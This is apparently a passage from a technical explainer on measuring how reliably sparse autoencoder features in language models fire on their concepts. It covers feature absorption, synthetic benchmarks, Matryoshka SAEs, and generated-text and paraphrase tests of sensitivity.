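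Cosine similarity passed, as did the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the two rates over a range of thresholds. But adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations can ruin the results of cosine similarity. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend Pearson correlation, which is unaffected by such constants.

Passing the tests shows only that a metric reacts to these two errors. Also, when a real explanation is too broad, it adds related items, such as bears and monkeys for "animal", rather than arbitrary pictures. When the researchers used such broader categories for 1,000 image classes, uniform correlation still fell for 99.6% of neurons. Top-and-random correlation fell for 70%, up from 47% with random labels, but it still failed.

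### Why top-and-random correlation fails

In these tests, the top-and-random samples contained 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 random ones. The extra labels can affect the score only if they appear in the sample. If the concept occurs in a share γ of inputs, the test adds labels to another share γ, and the chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs has an extra label is

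1 − (1 − γ)²⁵

This is 93% for a concept found in 10% of inputs and 22% for one found in 1%. In the simulations with ideal neurons, the score fell in 93% and 23% of runs, almost exactly as the formula predicts. For a concept found in 0.1% of inputs, it fell in under 3% of runs. Uniform correlation fell in every run.

The uniform simulations used 500,000 inputs, so sample size explains part of the difference. A uniform sample of 50 texts would probably contain no instance of a rare concept. But a larger mixture of top and random texts would still be misleading.

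Suppose a feature fires on 1% of texts and its explanation covers those and another 1%, so the feature's true sensitivity is 50%. A sample of 500 top texts and 500 random ones would contain about 505 texts on which the feature fires and 5 that the explanation wrongly covers. The feature's sensitivity would appear to be 99% (505 out of 510), and the correlation would be about 0.99, compared with about 0.70 in a large uniform sample.

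Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains why explanations with high simulation scores had such low F1 scores in Huang and colleagues' experiment. They support this with a second comparison, which measured how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones for neurons whose function is known, mostly from the last layer of image classifiers. Uniform correlation scored 0.88 out of a perfect 1. Top-and-random correlation scored 0.66, about the same as specificity alone, at 0.67. Few neurons in earlier layers have a known function to test against, and they may behave differently.

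### Oversampling with a correction

Oikarinen and colleagues accept that researchers may need to oversample strongly activating inputs, because raters would otherwise spend most of their time on irrelevant ones. Researchers then have to reweight the sample in the final calculation. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) used this kind of importance sampling for vision models, with 180 inputs per neuron and three people rating each input. A statistical method for combining the ratings reduced the number of ratings needed. According to its project page, the two techniques together made evaluation about 40 times cheaper, though the expected error in the correlation was still 20% to 25%.

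For sensitivity, it makes sense to oversample by explanation as well as by activation. In the first section's table, a harmful-requests feature fires on 500 of 100,000 texts and misses 550 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Suppose a cheap filter flags 800 of the silent texts, including 500 of the misses, and people read a sample from each group:

| Group | Texts | Texts read | Harmful among them | Estimated harmful texts in group |
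|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 500 | 100 | 90 | 450 |
| Silent, flagged by the filter | 800 | 200 | 125 | 500 |
| Silent, not flagged | 98,700 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated sensitivity is 450 out of 950, or 47%, close to the true 45%. Weighting the groups by size corrects for the oversampling, and reading the flagged texts corrects for the filter's false positives. The last group remains a source of error because it contains another 50 harmful requests. A sample of 200 has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a single one would lower the estimate to 31%.

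## First-letter features and why a feature misses clear cases

When a feature doesn't fire on a text that a filter selected, the filter may have selected the text by mistake. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, avoided this problem by studying the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. The features for particular letters still missed obvious cases. One cause, which the researchers named absorption, is that a general feature doesn't fire because a more specific feature fires in its place.

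### A concept with exact labels

Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for that model. Each SAE had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. The prompt gave Gemma a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by the same phrase with a new word, such as "dog". Chanin and colleagues took the activation vector from the new word's token. Every test word was a single token made up of English letters.

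A feature could also miss a word because Gemma's activations don't encode the word's first letter. To check for this, the researchers trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. If the S probe correctly classifies "short" as starting with S, the activation vector contains that information, and an SAE could in principle find it.

The researchers also used the probes to find the feature for each letter. A probe's weights on the numbers in the activation vector form a direction. For S, they picked the feature whose encoder weights had the highest cosine similarity with the S probe's direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Usually one or two features stood out clearly. A second method, choosing the single feature that best predicts the letter, gave nearly the same results.

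No SAE matched the probes' F1 score. When few features were active on a token, the letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity, which the researchers call precision and recall, and the reverse was true when many were active. The average F1 was highest with around 25 to 50 active features in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best number varied by letter. Features for rare letters such as Z did best in the SAEs with the fewest active features.

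### The S feature that misses "short"

In one layer 3 SAE, feature 6510 detects words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. Its sensitivity must be at least 68%, because a lower sensitivity would give a lower F1 even with perfect specificity. Yet the feature doesn't fire on "short", a word that both Gemma and the probe get right.

Feature 1085 fires there instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, so its activating examples show no obvious link to spelling. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

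To check whether Gemma uses this, Chanin and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero and measured how much Gemma's score for S changed relative to the average score of the other letters. On "short", feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. They then removed only the part of the feature's direction that lies along the S probe and repeated the test. The effect disappeared, so Gemma had been getting the letter S from the feature for "short".

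The researchers also tried to make Gemma name a different letter by turning off the correct letter's feature and turning on another letter's. This worked quite well in the best SAEs, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could partly explain this, since turning off feature 6510 does nothing on a word where it is already inactive.

### Why training rewards absorption

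Absorption follows from the SAE's training loss, which adds a penalty for active features to the reconstruction error. If p and c are perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for "is the word short", then the activation vector for "short" is p + c, because the word always starts with S.

An SAE can represent this with two features, one along p and one along c, each with a value of 1. The penalty is then 1 + 1 = 2 (times λ). But it could also use a single feature along (p + c)/√2, which has length 1 too. With a value of √2, or about 1.41, that feature rebuilds the vector exactly:

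√2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c

Both solutions give a perfect reconstruction, but the second has a penalty of 1.41 instead of 2 and one active feature instead of two.

| Word | Activation vector | Separate features: values for S and "short" | Penalty | Absorption: values for S and "short" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | p | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| short | p + c | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

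The S feature has to stay silent on "short", or the reconstruction would contain too much of p. An encoder with the weights p − c achieves this:

on "snake": (p − c) · p = 1

on "short": (p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0

Training can also reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider a "short" feature that takes over a share δ of the S direction, so that its own direction is proportional to c + δp and the value of the S feature on "short" falls to 1 − δ. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. With the penalty used here, the cost on "short" is

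(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. It falls the whole way, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. (The researchers' own proof ignores the length of the feature's direction, which makes the cost fall from 2 to 1.)

A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption still helps it by freeing one of the k places for another feature. The researchers found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE, a variant that limits the average number of active features over a batch of inputs.

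The researchers confirmed the mechanism with artificial activations built from four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that direction 1 (present in 5% of inputs) occurred only together with direction 0 (present in 25%). The feature for direction 0 stopped firing whenever direction 1 was present, so its sensitivity fell to 20/25, or 80%, although its specificity was still perfect.

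Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of direction 0 varied, its feature still fired weakly on some inputs that contained both directions. In one example its value was 0.22 instead of 1, so whether it counts as a miss depends on the threshold. The value fell to zero when direction 0 was a quarter weaker. In another test, direction 1 occurred without direction 0 in 5% of cases. The feature for direction 0 then had a value of 0.67 when both were present, so absorption was weaker but still occurred.

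### Counting absorbed words

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first identified the main feature or features for each letter. They then collected the words on which all of these were silent but the probe was right, and estimated how much each of the other features affected Gemma's answer. They counted a word as absorbed if the most influential feature had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's. The rate is

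absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe correctly recognises

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on two other models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. Both trends fit the derivation. A wider SAE has room for more features like "short", each of which can fire on a word in place of the S feature, and a tighter limit on active features increases the benefit of using one fewer.

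The method probably undercounts because it misses cases where several specific features together represent the first letter, and cases where the main feature still fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma. After that, the model has copied the letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so changing the features on the word has little effect.

Later versions avoid the last problem by measuring how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, does this. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports both full absorption, which requires the main features to be inactive and another feature to supply at least 40% of the probe's signal, and fractional absorption,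 which also includes partial cases. These versions don't check that Gemma uses the absorbing feature, and their rates are not directly comparable with the original ones.

### Splitting, absorption and mistaken explanations

A feature can also miss cases because of feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. In one SAE for Gemma's first layer, feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". Each has low sensitivity to "starts with L", but together they cover it. Chanin and colleagues detect a split by training a classifier on a letter's best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of the split. Typical splits raise F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, whereas a feature that has absorbed a single word raises it very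 little.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes splitting from absorption by the sets of inputs that activate each feature. In a split, the narrow features activate on sets that barely overlap, and the union of these sets is roughly the set that activates the broad feature. In absorption, the broad feature still exists but does not activate on some inputs that belong to a more specific concept.

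A mistaken explanation is a third possibility. The three causes predict different things about sensitivity:

| Cause | Which cases the feature misses | What raises the measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A whole subtype, such as words with a capital L | Adding the few other parts of the split |
| Absorption | Specific cases that have features of their own, such as "short" | Adding the absorbing features, possibly hundreds |
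| Mistaken explanation | Every case where the stated concept and the real one differ | Correcting the explanation |

Gemma uses one general property for words that start with S, and the SAE divides it between features. The evidence is the experiment in which Gemma relied on the S direction inside feature 1085. This is an argument against describing feature 6510 as detecting "words that start with S, except short" and so on for every other exception. That description would make its sensitivity 100%. The Arabic feature's gaps at "al-" look similar, but confirming absorption there would take the same kind of test.

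*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) suggests that a model might represent "is the letter L" as two properties, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. An SAE that splits the concept into these two features would then be faithful to the model, and the low sensitivity of each feature would come from the researcher's choice of concept.

Features can also interfere with one another without any hierarchy. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares the learned features that fire when two artificial features occur separately with those that fire when they occur together. With 10 artificial features, some learned features stopped firing when the two occurred together, but hardly any new ones started firing. With 50 or 100, the effect was mostly mild, especially in wider SAEs.

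*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" in a second sense, to describe a dictionary that represents a family such as fruit by one shared direction instead of having separate features for apples, bananas and pears. That would reduce sensitivity to the specific concepts, not to the general one.

### Testing SAEs on known features

The first-letter task gives exact labels for 26 concepts, all about spelling. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to get exact labels for thousands of features at once. Its inputs are artificial activation vectors of 768 numbers, made without text or a language model. To make each vector, a program chooses which of 16,384 known features are present, gives each of those a strength, and adds up their directions. The most common features are present in up to 40% of inputs and the rarest in about 0.05%.

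About two thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 family trees, in which a child feature can be present only if its parent is. This condition produces absorption. Features also overlap in direction, and some tend to occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on these vectors, each with 4,096 features. They matched each learned feature with the known feature whose direction was most similar. The program records which known features are present, so sensitivity and specificity can be computed by counting, without a filter.

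The best design reached an average F1 of about 0.88. By the same reasoning as for feature 6510, its average sensitivity must be at least 79%. Linear probes on the same vectors reached an F1 of 0.974 and a sensitivity of 96.8%, so the vectors contained most of the information the SAE features missed. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from the correct labels and had a separately tuned threshold for each feature, while an SAE feature counted as firing at any value above zero.

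As in Gemma, allowing more active features raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. A low limit reduces sensitivity partly because an input can contain more known features than the SAE can activate at once. According to documentation from Decode Research, an average input contains about 25 of the 4,096 most common known features. If an SAE had one feature for each of the 4,096 but only 15 could be active at a time, it would miss at least 10 of the 25, or 40% of all occurrences, however well it had learned them.

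Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one after another, reconstructed the vectors best but had poor F1 scores for detection. They seem to have exploited accidental overlaps between directions. F1 also fell for every SAE design when the strength of the known features varied more, because weak occurrences are hard to distinguish from such overlaps. Both problems can also cause misses, and overall sensitivity can't separate them from absorption.

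The benchmark's main limitation is that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess what a language model's features are like. Nobody knows how many there are, how strongly they correlate or how many form strict hierarchies, and some concepts may not correspond to single directions. The researchers present the benchmark as a minimum test because a design that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. Even a design that passes might still fail on a real model, and the 79% figure doesn't measure the sensitivity of features in Gemma or Claude.

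### Whether less absorption means higher sensitivity

The Matryoshka SAE had the best F1 of the designs on SynthSAEBench. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues created it to prevent absorption (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). In the version for Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 features must rebuild the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors of these nested reconstructions.

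Suppose the S feature is in the first group of 2,048 and the "short" feature comes later. If the S feature didn't activate on "short", the first group couldn't rebuild the S part, so absorption would now increase the loss. This protection doesn't apply when both features are in the same group.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general female-word feature that still fired on "Lily".

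On Gemma, they compared Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs at an average of 40 active features per token:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 72% | 70% |

Reconstruction was slightly worse, and training took about 50% longer. The advantage also seems to hold as SAEs grow. In *SAEBench*, absorption increased with width for every other design but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin's 2026 audit of that benchmark did not cover the absorption measure. For the measures it did cover, differences of up to 0.086 between single runs could be noise, which is far below the gap of 0.44 here.

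A lower absorption rate removes one cause of misses, but it doesn't measure sensitivity. If the main features did not fire in any absorbed case, a rate of 0.49 would mean that they caught at most 51% of the words the probe recognised. A rate of 0.05 would raise that ceiling to 95%, but the features could still miss words for other reasons. The higher F1 on SynthSAEBench also suggests better sensitivity, but some of the gain may come from specificity, which raises F1 too. The clearest direct evidence comes from Bussmann and colleagues' artificial data, where general features in a Matryoshka SAE kept firing alongside the specific ones, while those in an ordinary SAE did not.

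A further objection, from a commenter on the forum post where Karvonen, Rager and colleagues announced *SAEBench*, is that the theory behind the Matryoshka design requires a narrow SAE to reconstruct general features perfectly, which doesn't seem to happen. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an SAE with fewer features than the model tends to mix several of the model's features into one, which is a reason to expect imperfect reconstruction. The first group of features in a Matryoshka SAE is a very narrow SAE, so its general features may have fewer gaps but still contain parts of other concepts.

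## Generated text in place of filtered text

First letters and artificial features have exact labels, but most features in a language model's SAE do not. To measure the sensitivity of features without exact labels, Tian and colleagues showed a language model a feature's activating examples, asked for more texts of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. The method needs neither a labelled dataset nor an explanation of the feature.

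### Bad explanations and bad features

In earlier work, EleutherAI took 300 explanations of GPT-2 features and, for each one, asked a language model to write 10 texts that should activate the feature. Many of the explanations failed to produce activating texts. The model writing the texts may have been too weak, or the explanations may have left out context needed to activate the features.

It's also possible that the features themselves were flawed. A neuron is part of the model, so if it doesn't fire on texts that match its explanation, the explanation is wrong. An SAE feature is only a learned approximation of something in the model, so a low score may reflect a bad explanation, a bad feature or both.

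*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but has the explanation "belt". A language model that sees only the explanation will mostly write about ordinary belts, and the feature won't fire. FADE is a set of tests that tries to locate such faults by also having a model rate natural texts. The belt explanation scores well on the rating test because the feature's strongest activations do contain the word. But Puri and colleagues choose the natural texts by how strongly the feature fires, so a feature that represents belts in general but fails to fire on most mentions of them could get similar scores.

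Tian and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving explanations out of the prompt. When they added automatically written ones, the generated texts became less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue for the same change in tests of interpretability. They consider a feature interpretable if people can tell from examples when it will fire, even if nobody can put the concept into a few words. In their test, a person sees four texts that activate the feature and one that does not, and must pick the odd one out. Across 56 features, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

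### From 15 examples to a score

Tian and colleagues ran each model and SAE over 2 million tokens of ordinary text. For each feature they tested, they collected the 10 strongest activating examples and five more drawn at random, with a bias towards stronger activations. They trimmed each example to the activating token and the 10 tokens on either side.

GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, then received all 15 examples with the activating tokens marked. The prompt told it to keep whatever the examples had in common and to vary only what varied among them. For a feature that fires on the word "resource" in text about software, one of the new texts asked how to set up a resource directory in a Python web application. The score is

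sensitivity = generated texts on which the feature fires / all generated texts

Each feature was tested on 10 texts, all from a single request, because separate requests had produced less varied texts. (The test of explanations in *Semantic Regexes* makes 10 separate requests instead.)

Tian and colleagues tested a feature only if they could find 15 activating examples and the feature still fired on at least 90% of them (at least 14) after shortening. Without the second rule, a feature that needs a long passage to fire would fail on the generated texts just because they are short.

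Any activation above zero counts as a success, which is lenient. *SAGE* (2025), which generates texts from explanations, requires an activation above half the maximum in the feature's top 10 examples. Suppose the maximum is 8, and a feature fires on nine of 10 generated texts, but its activation exceeds 4 on only three of them. Its sensitivity is 90% by the first rule and 30% by the second. Puri and colleagues don't need a threshold, because they compare every generated text with every random natural text and count how often the generated one activates the feature more strongly.

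### Interpretable features that miss similar texts

The most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 of its features, and 2,061 passed both selection rules. Most of these had high sensitivity, but the scores ranged from 0 to 1.

The correlation between sensitivity and an automated interpretability score was only 0.24. The score measures how well a language model can use a feature's explanation to predict where the feature fires. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, 23 had 0.2 or less, and eight never fired on a generated text.

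Poor sensitivity is uncommon among the interpretable features that passed selection, affecting about one in 16. But 82 of the 10,000 sampled features had it, and at that rate the whole SAE would have roughly 8,000.

With only 10 texts per feature, some low scores will be bad luck. If the texts are independent, the chances are as follows:

| True sensitivity | Chance of scoring 0.5 or less | Chance of scoring 0.2 or less |
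|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 70% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 62% | 5% |

Even if all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 70%, only about two would score 0.2 or less, so luck can't explain the 23 that did, though it could explain a fair number of the 82. A score of 5 out of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76%, and a perfect score is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 72%. The real uncertainty is larger because texts from the same request resemble one another. More texts, from several requests with different examples, would give a better estimate for any feature that a researcher plans to rely on.

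Noise in both scores also weakens the correlation between them. Tian and colleagues examined features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores and found that most seemed interpretable. Sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with how often a feature fires (−0.06) and with how close its direction is to that of its nearest neighbour in the SAE (0.06).

### Checking the missed texts with people

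A low score counts against a feature only if the generated texts belong with its activating examples. To check this, annotators compared each of 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where the text came from. All the features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9.

| Source of the text | Number | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the feature, but the feature didn't fire | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one text "unrelated" |
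| Another activating example of the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different, random feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Generated texts that don't belong to the concept would therefore change the scores only slightly. Suppose a feature fires on 86 of 100 generated texts. If 21% of the 14 misses, about three texts, were off-concept, removing them would raise the sensitivity from 86% to 89%.

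The check is small, however. The 95% confidence intervals are about 67% to 87% for the missed texts and 64% to 93% for the real examples, so the two rates could differ by much more than four points. One of the three authors ran the study and another helped with the annotation. Hiding the source of each text reduces the risk of bias, but independent annotators would be better. The texts for random features were also very easy to reject. Texts for a closely related feature would have shown whether the annotators could notice finer differences.

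Such differences matter because a feature may depend on something that people overlook. For instance, the neuron for days of the week sometimes needed the word "on" before the day. If a generated text lacked that word, an annotator could easily call it indistinguishable from the examples, even though the neuron should not fire on it. Having annotators rate generated texts on which the features fired would have helped. If these texts got higher ratings than the ones the features missed, that would suggest that the misses are partly due to worse texts.

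### Sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 SAEs from Gemma Scope, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, starting with 2,500 features from each. The features that passed selection had an average sensitivity between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of missed texts was roughly twice as high in the larger SAEs.

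Wider SAEs contain more rare features, which might have explained the drop in sensitivity. The researchers reweighted the features to give every SAE the same distribution of firing rates, and sensitivity still fell with width.

Chance firing doesn't explain the gap between the widths either. In a 65,000-feature SAE with 200 features active per token, an average feature fires on 0.3% of tokens, so it would fire by chance in about 6% of 21-token texts. The correction for random firing given earlier lowers a sensitivity of 0.94 only to 0.936, which hardly changes the gap.

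Sensitivity also declined with width in smaller SAEs of seven types, trained on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, but the size of that decline is less clear. An appendix table gives an average sensitivity of 0.984 for the Gemma SAEs with 4,000 features and 0.978 to 0.986 for those with 65,000, which would make the decline negligible. These figures may instead be the share of shortened examples on which the features still fire, since the selection rule keeps that share above 90%.

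Absorption is one possible cause, because it increases with width in most SAE designs. Splitting is less likely, because each narrower feature is tested on texts like its own examples, so it can still score 100%.

Absorption is unlikely to be the whole reason sensitivity falls with SAE width, because sensitivity also fell in Matryoshka SAEs, which have much less absorption than the other six types. Wider SAEs may also have subtler features that are harder for GPT-4.1-mini to imitate from 15 examples. Repeating the human check on features from a narrow and a wide SAE would help test this, though only for differences that annotators can see.

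Tian and colleagues also found that, at a given width, SAEs with more active features per token had higher sensitivity. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* found the opposite for rare features, and found that width had almost no effect.

### Sensitivity to a feature's own examples

The figures of 0.85 and above measure a different quantity from the much lower figures in Anthropic's filtering experiment, in which three features fired on fewer than half of the snippets about their concepts. A filter selects texts that match a named concept, whereas GPT-4.1-mini writes texts that match whatever the feature's activating examples have in common.

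Feature B from the first section catches most requests about explosives but no other harmful requests. Its 15 examples would nearly all be about explosives, and so would the texts generated from them. Its sensitivity would be around 90% by this method, but only 4.5% for "harmful requests". Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for tourist attractions might also do well on generated texts, because a language model copying its examples would be unlikely to write about the history of Angkor Wat.

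Tian and colleagues intend the measure to test a feature against a perfect explanation, one that covers only texts indistinguishable from the examples. The measure is useful for judging whether an SAE has learned a consistent feature, but not whether that feature would detect harmful requests well.

The method can still find a gap in a feature if the writing model generalises beyond the examples. The feature for words starting with S never fires on "short", so "short" can't be the activating word in any of its examples. GPT-4.1-mini might still recognise the pattern and write a text around "short". But if absorbed words like "short" make up 5% of the S words it chooses, there is a 60% chance that none of the 10 texts contains one. The prompt makes broader gaps harder to find because it forbids types of variation that the examples don't have.

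### Features that never reach the test

The selection rules remove most features from wide SAEs:

| Width | Average number of features checked per SAE | Kept | Excluded by the 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 990 | 59% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 798 | 67% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 629 | 73% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 485 | 79% |

In a million-feature SAE, the reported average therefore covers only about a fifth of the features. If that fifth has an average sensitivity of 0.86, the average across all features could in principle be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.97.

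Many of the excluded features probably depend on context more than 10 tokens back, such as the topic of a document. Others may be unreliable and stop firing after any small change to the text, so the rule would remove the very features that a sensitivity test should catch. Tian and colleagues accept that the rule may favour simpler features. They repeated the comparison with other cut-offs, and sensitivity fell as SAE width increased each time. If the excluded features are less sensitive than the rest, the real decline could be steeper than measured, because wider SAEs lose more of them.

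Longer examples and longer generated texts would let more of these features through. Rare features are a separate problem, because finding fifteen examples in 2 million tokens requires a feature to fire in at least one text per 133,000 tokens or so. A feature for something that occurs once in 12 million tokens, about the limit for Anthropic's largest SAE, would need a search of around 180 million tokens. That is feasible because a researcher only has to run the model and the SAE, without having another language model read the text.

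### The generator's habits

Text generated by a language model is less varied than text in a large dataset. EleutherAI warns that generated text may cover only some of the situations in which a feature should fire. For example, if a feature should fire on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the model might write only "don't stop".

Suppose a concept appears in two forms that are equally common in natural text, and a feature fires on 95% of one and 45% of the other. The feature's true sensitivity is 70%. If nine in ten generated texts use the first form, the measured sensitivity will be 90%. The choice of examples makes this overestimate worse, because most of them are the feature's strongest activations and probably show the form it detects best.

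To check for copying and repetition, Tian and colleagues measured how often two texts share a run of tokens leading up to the activating one:

| Pair of texts | Share 2 or more tokens | Share 5 or more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two activating examples | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| Generated text and activating example | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| Two generated texts | 27.9% | 4.3% |

GPT-4.1-mini rarely copied long passages, but its texts were somewhat more alike than the real ones. The comparison covers only exact wording, so 10 texts could pass it even if they all described the same kind of situation.

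The word that should activate the feature also tends to come too early in the generated texts. In about 30% of them, five or fewer tokens come before it, compared with 10 in a typical example. Features failed to activate on these texts more often, though they still activated on most of them. Three of the eight interpretable features with a sensitivity of zero may have scored zero because their texts began with the target word. A prompt that asked for a longer opening might fix this.

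AI-written text has its own style, and SAE features can respond to it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses features that respond to telltale cues in AI-written text to build strong classifiers for it. A feature could therefore miss a generated text because of the text's style rather than its subject. Testing the feature on texts generated by an unrelated model or written by people would show whether the misses persist.

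### Cost and coverage compared with filtering

The main advantage of generation is its low price. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini* page lists $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. If the prompt and examples take about 1,000 tokens and the generated texts about 400, testing one feature costs about a tenth of a cent, and testing 10,000 costs around $10. These figures exclude the cost of running the model and the SAE, which filtering also requires.

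Rating 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens with the same model would cost about $8 for the snippets alone. Adding 300 tokens of instructions and 100 tokens of written reasoning per snippet would bring the total to $53 for a single concept, which would pay for generating texts for about 50,000 features.

Almost none of this saving comes from skipping the explanation, since writing explanations with GPT-4o mini cost about $160 per million features at the prices EleutherAI gave in July 2024.

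Once a language model has rated filtered snippets for a concept, however, researchers can reuse them to test every feature of every SAE. Anthropic's researchers found a much more sensitive feature for tourist attractions this way. Generated texts are suitable only for testing the feature whose examples they were based on. They also don't measure specificity, so researchers would still need to run each feature on random natural texts.

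A researcher with a limited budget could generate texts to screen thousands of features for unreliable ones, then filter a dataset for the few concepts that matter most. The generated texts on which a feature failed could also show which kinds of instances the filter's criteria need to include.

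## Paraphrase, translation and change of script

A feature may fail to fire on a generated text because the content differs from the examples it imitates, because the wording differs, or because the imitation is poor. Researchers can narrow down the cause with a paired test. They take a text on which the feature fires, change its form but keep its meaning, and see whether the feature still fires. The new version can be a paraphrase, a translation or the same words in another script.

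The paired test needs neither a filter nor an explanation, because it compares each rewrite with its original text. But it can only find misses that are close to a text on which the feature already fires. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet's tourist attraction feature did not fire on a narration about Angkor Wat, and faithfully paraphrasing a holiday review would not produce that narration.

### Sensitivity as an average over paraphrases

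*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* defines the sensitivity of feature i as

Sᵢ = average, over the texts x on which i fires, of P(i fires on x′)

where x′ is a random paraphrase of x. Suppose a feature fires on two texts, and each has three paraphrases. If the feature fires on all three paraphrases of the first text but only one of the second, its sensitivity is (1 + 1/3)/2, or 67%.

The researchers trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features, on GPT-2 small. To separate the effects of k and width, they trained three SAEs for each of nine combinations of the two. Each figure below is an average over all the SAEs with that setting. They asked GPT-4o for paraphrases with different words and sentence structure, and checked by hand that the meaning was the same. They call a feature rare if it fires on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors and common if it fires on at least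 half.

| Setting | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.645 |
| k = 64 | 0.591 |
| k = 128 | 0.497 |
| Width 3,072 | 0.575 |
| Width 6,144 | 0.589 |
| Width 12,288 | 0.570 |

Quadrupling k lowered sensitivity by about 15 percentage points, while quadrupling the width made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so choosing SAEs by reconstruction error would favour those with less sensitive rare features. Common features kept a sensitivity above 0.95 even when width and k increased together.

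The absolute figures also depend heavily on the amount of training and the texts used for testing. For SAEs with 12,288 features and a k of 128, the sensitivity of rare features was 0.793 after training on 200,000 tokens but 0.585 after 10 million. The same SAEs scored 0.467 on a larger set of new texts, a drop almost as large as the effect of quadrupling k.

### Losing a place in the top k

Here is an invented example, with k = 4, of one feature losing its place to another:

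| Feature | Score on original | Rank | Margin | Score on paraphrase | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 1 |
| B | 4.1 | 2 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 2 |
| C | 2.0 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3 |
| D | 1.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 |
| E | 1.0 | 5 | – | 1.2 | 4 |

The margin is how far a selected feature's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring rejected feature, here E. Feature A's score falls by 0.3, and A is still selected. D's score falls by only 0.1, but E's rises by 0.2 and is now higher than D's, so D no longer fires. With a fixed threshold of 0.9 instead, D would fire on both versions.

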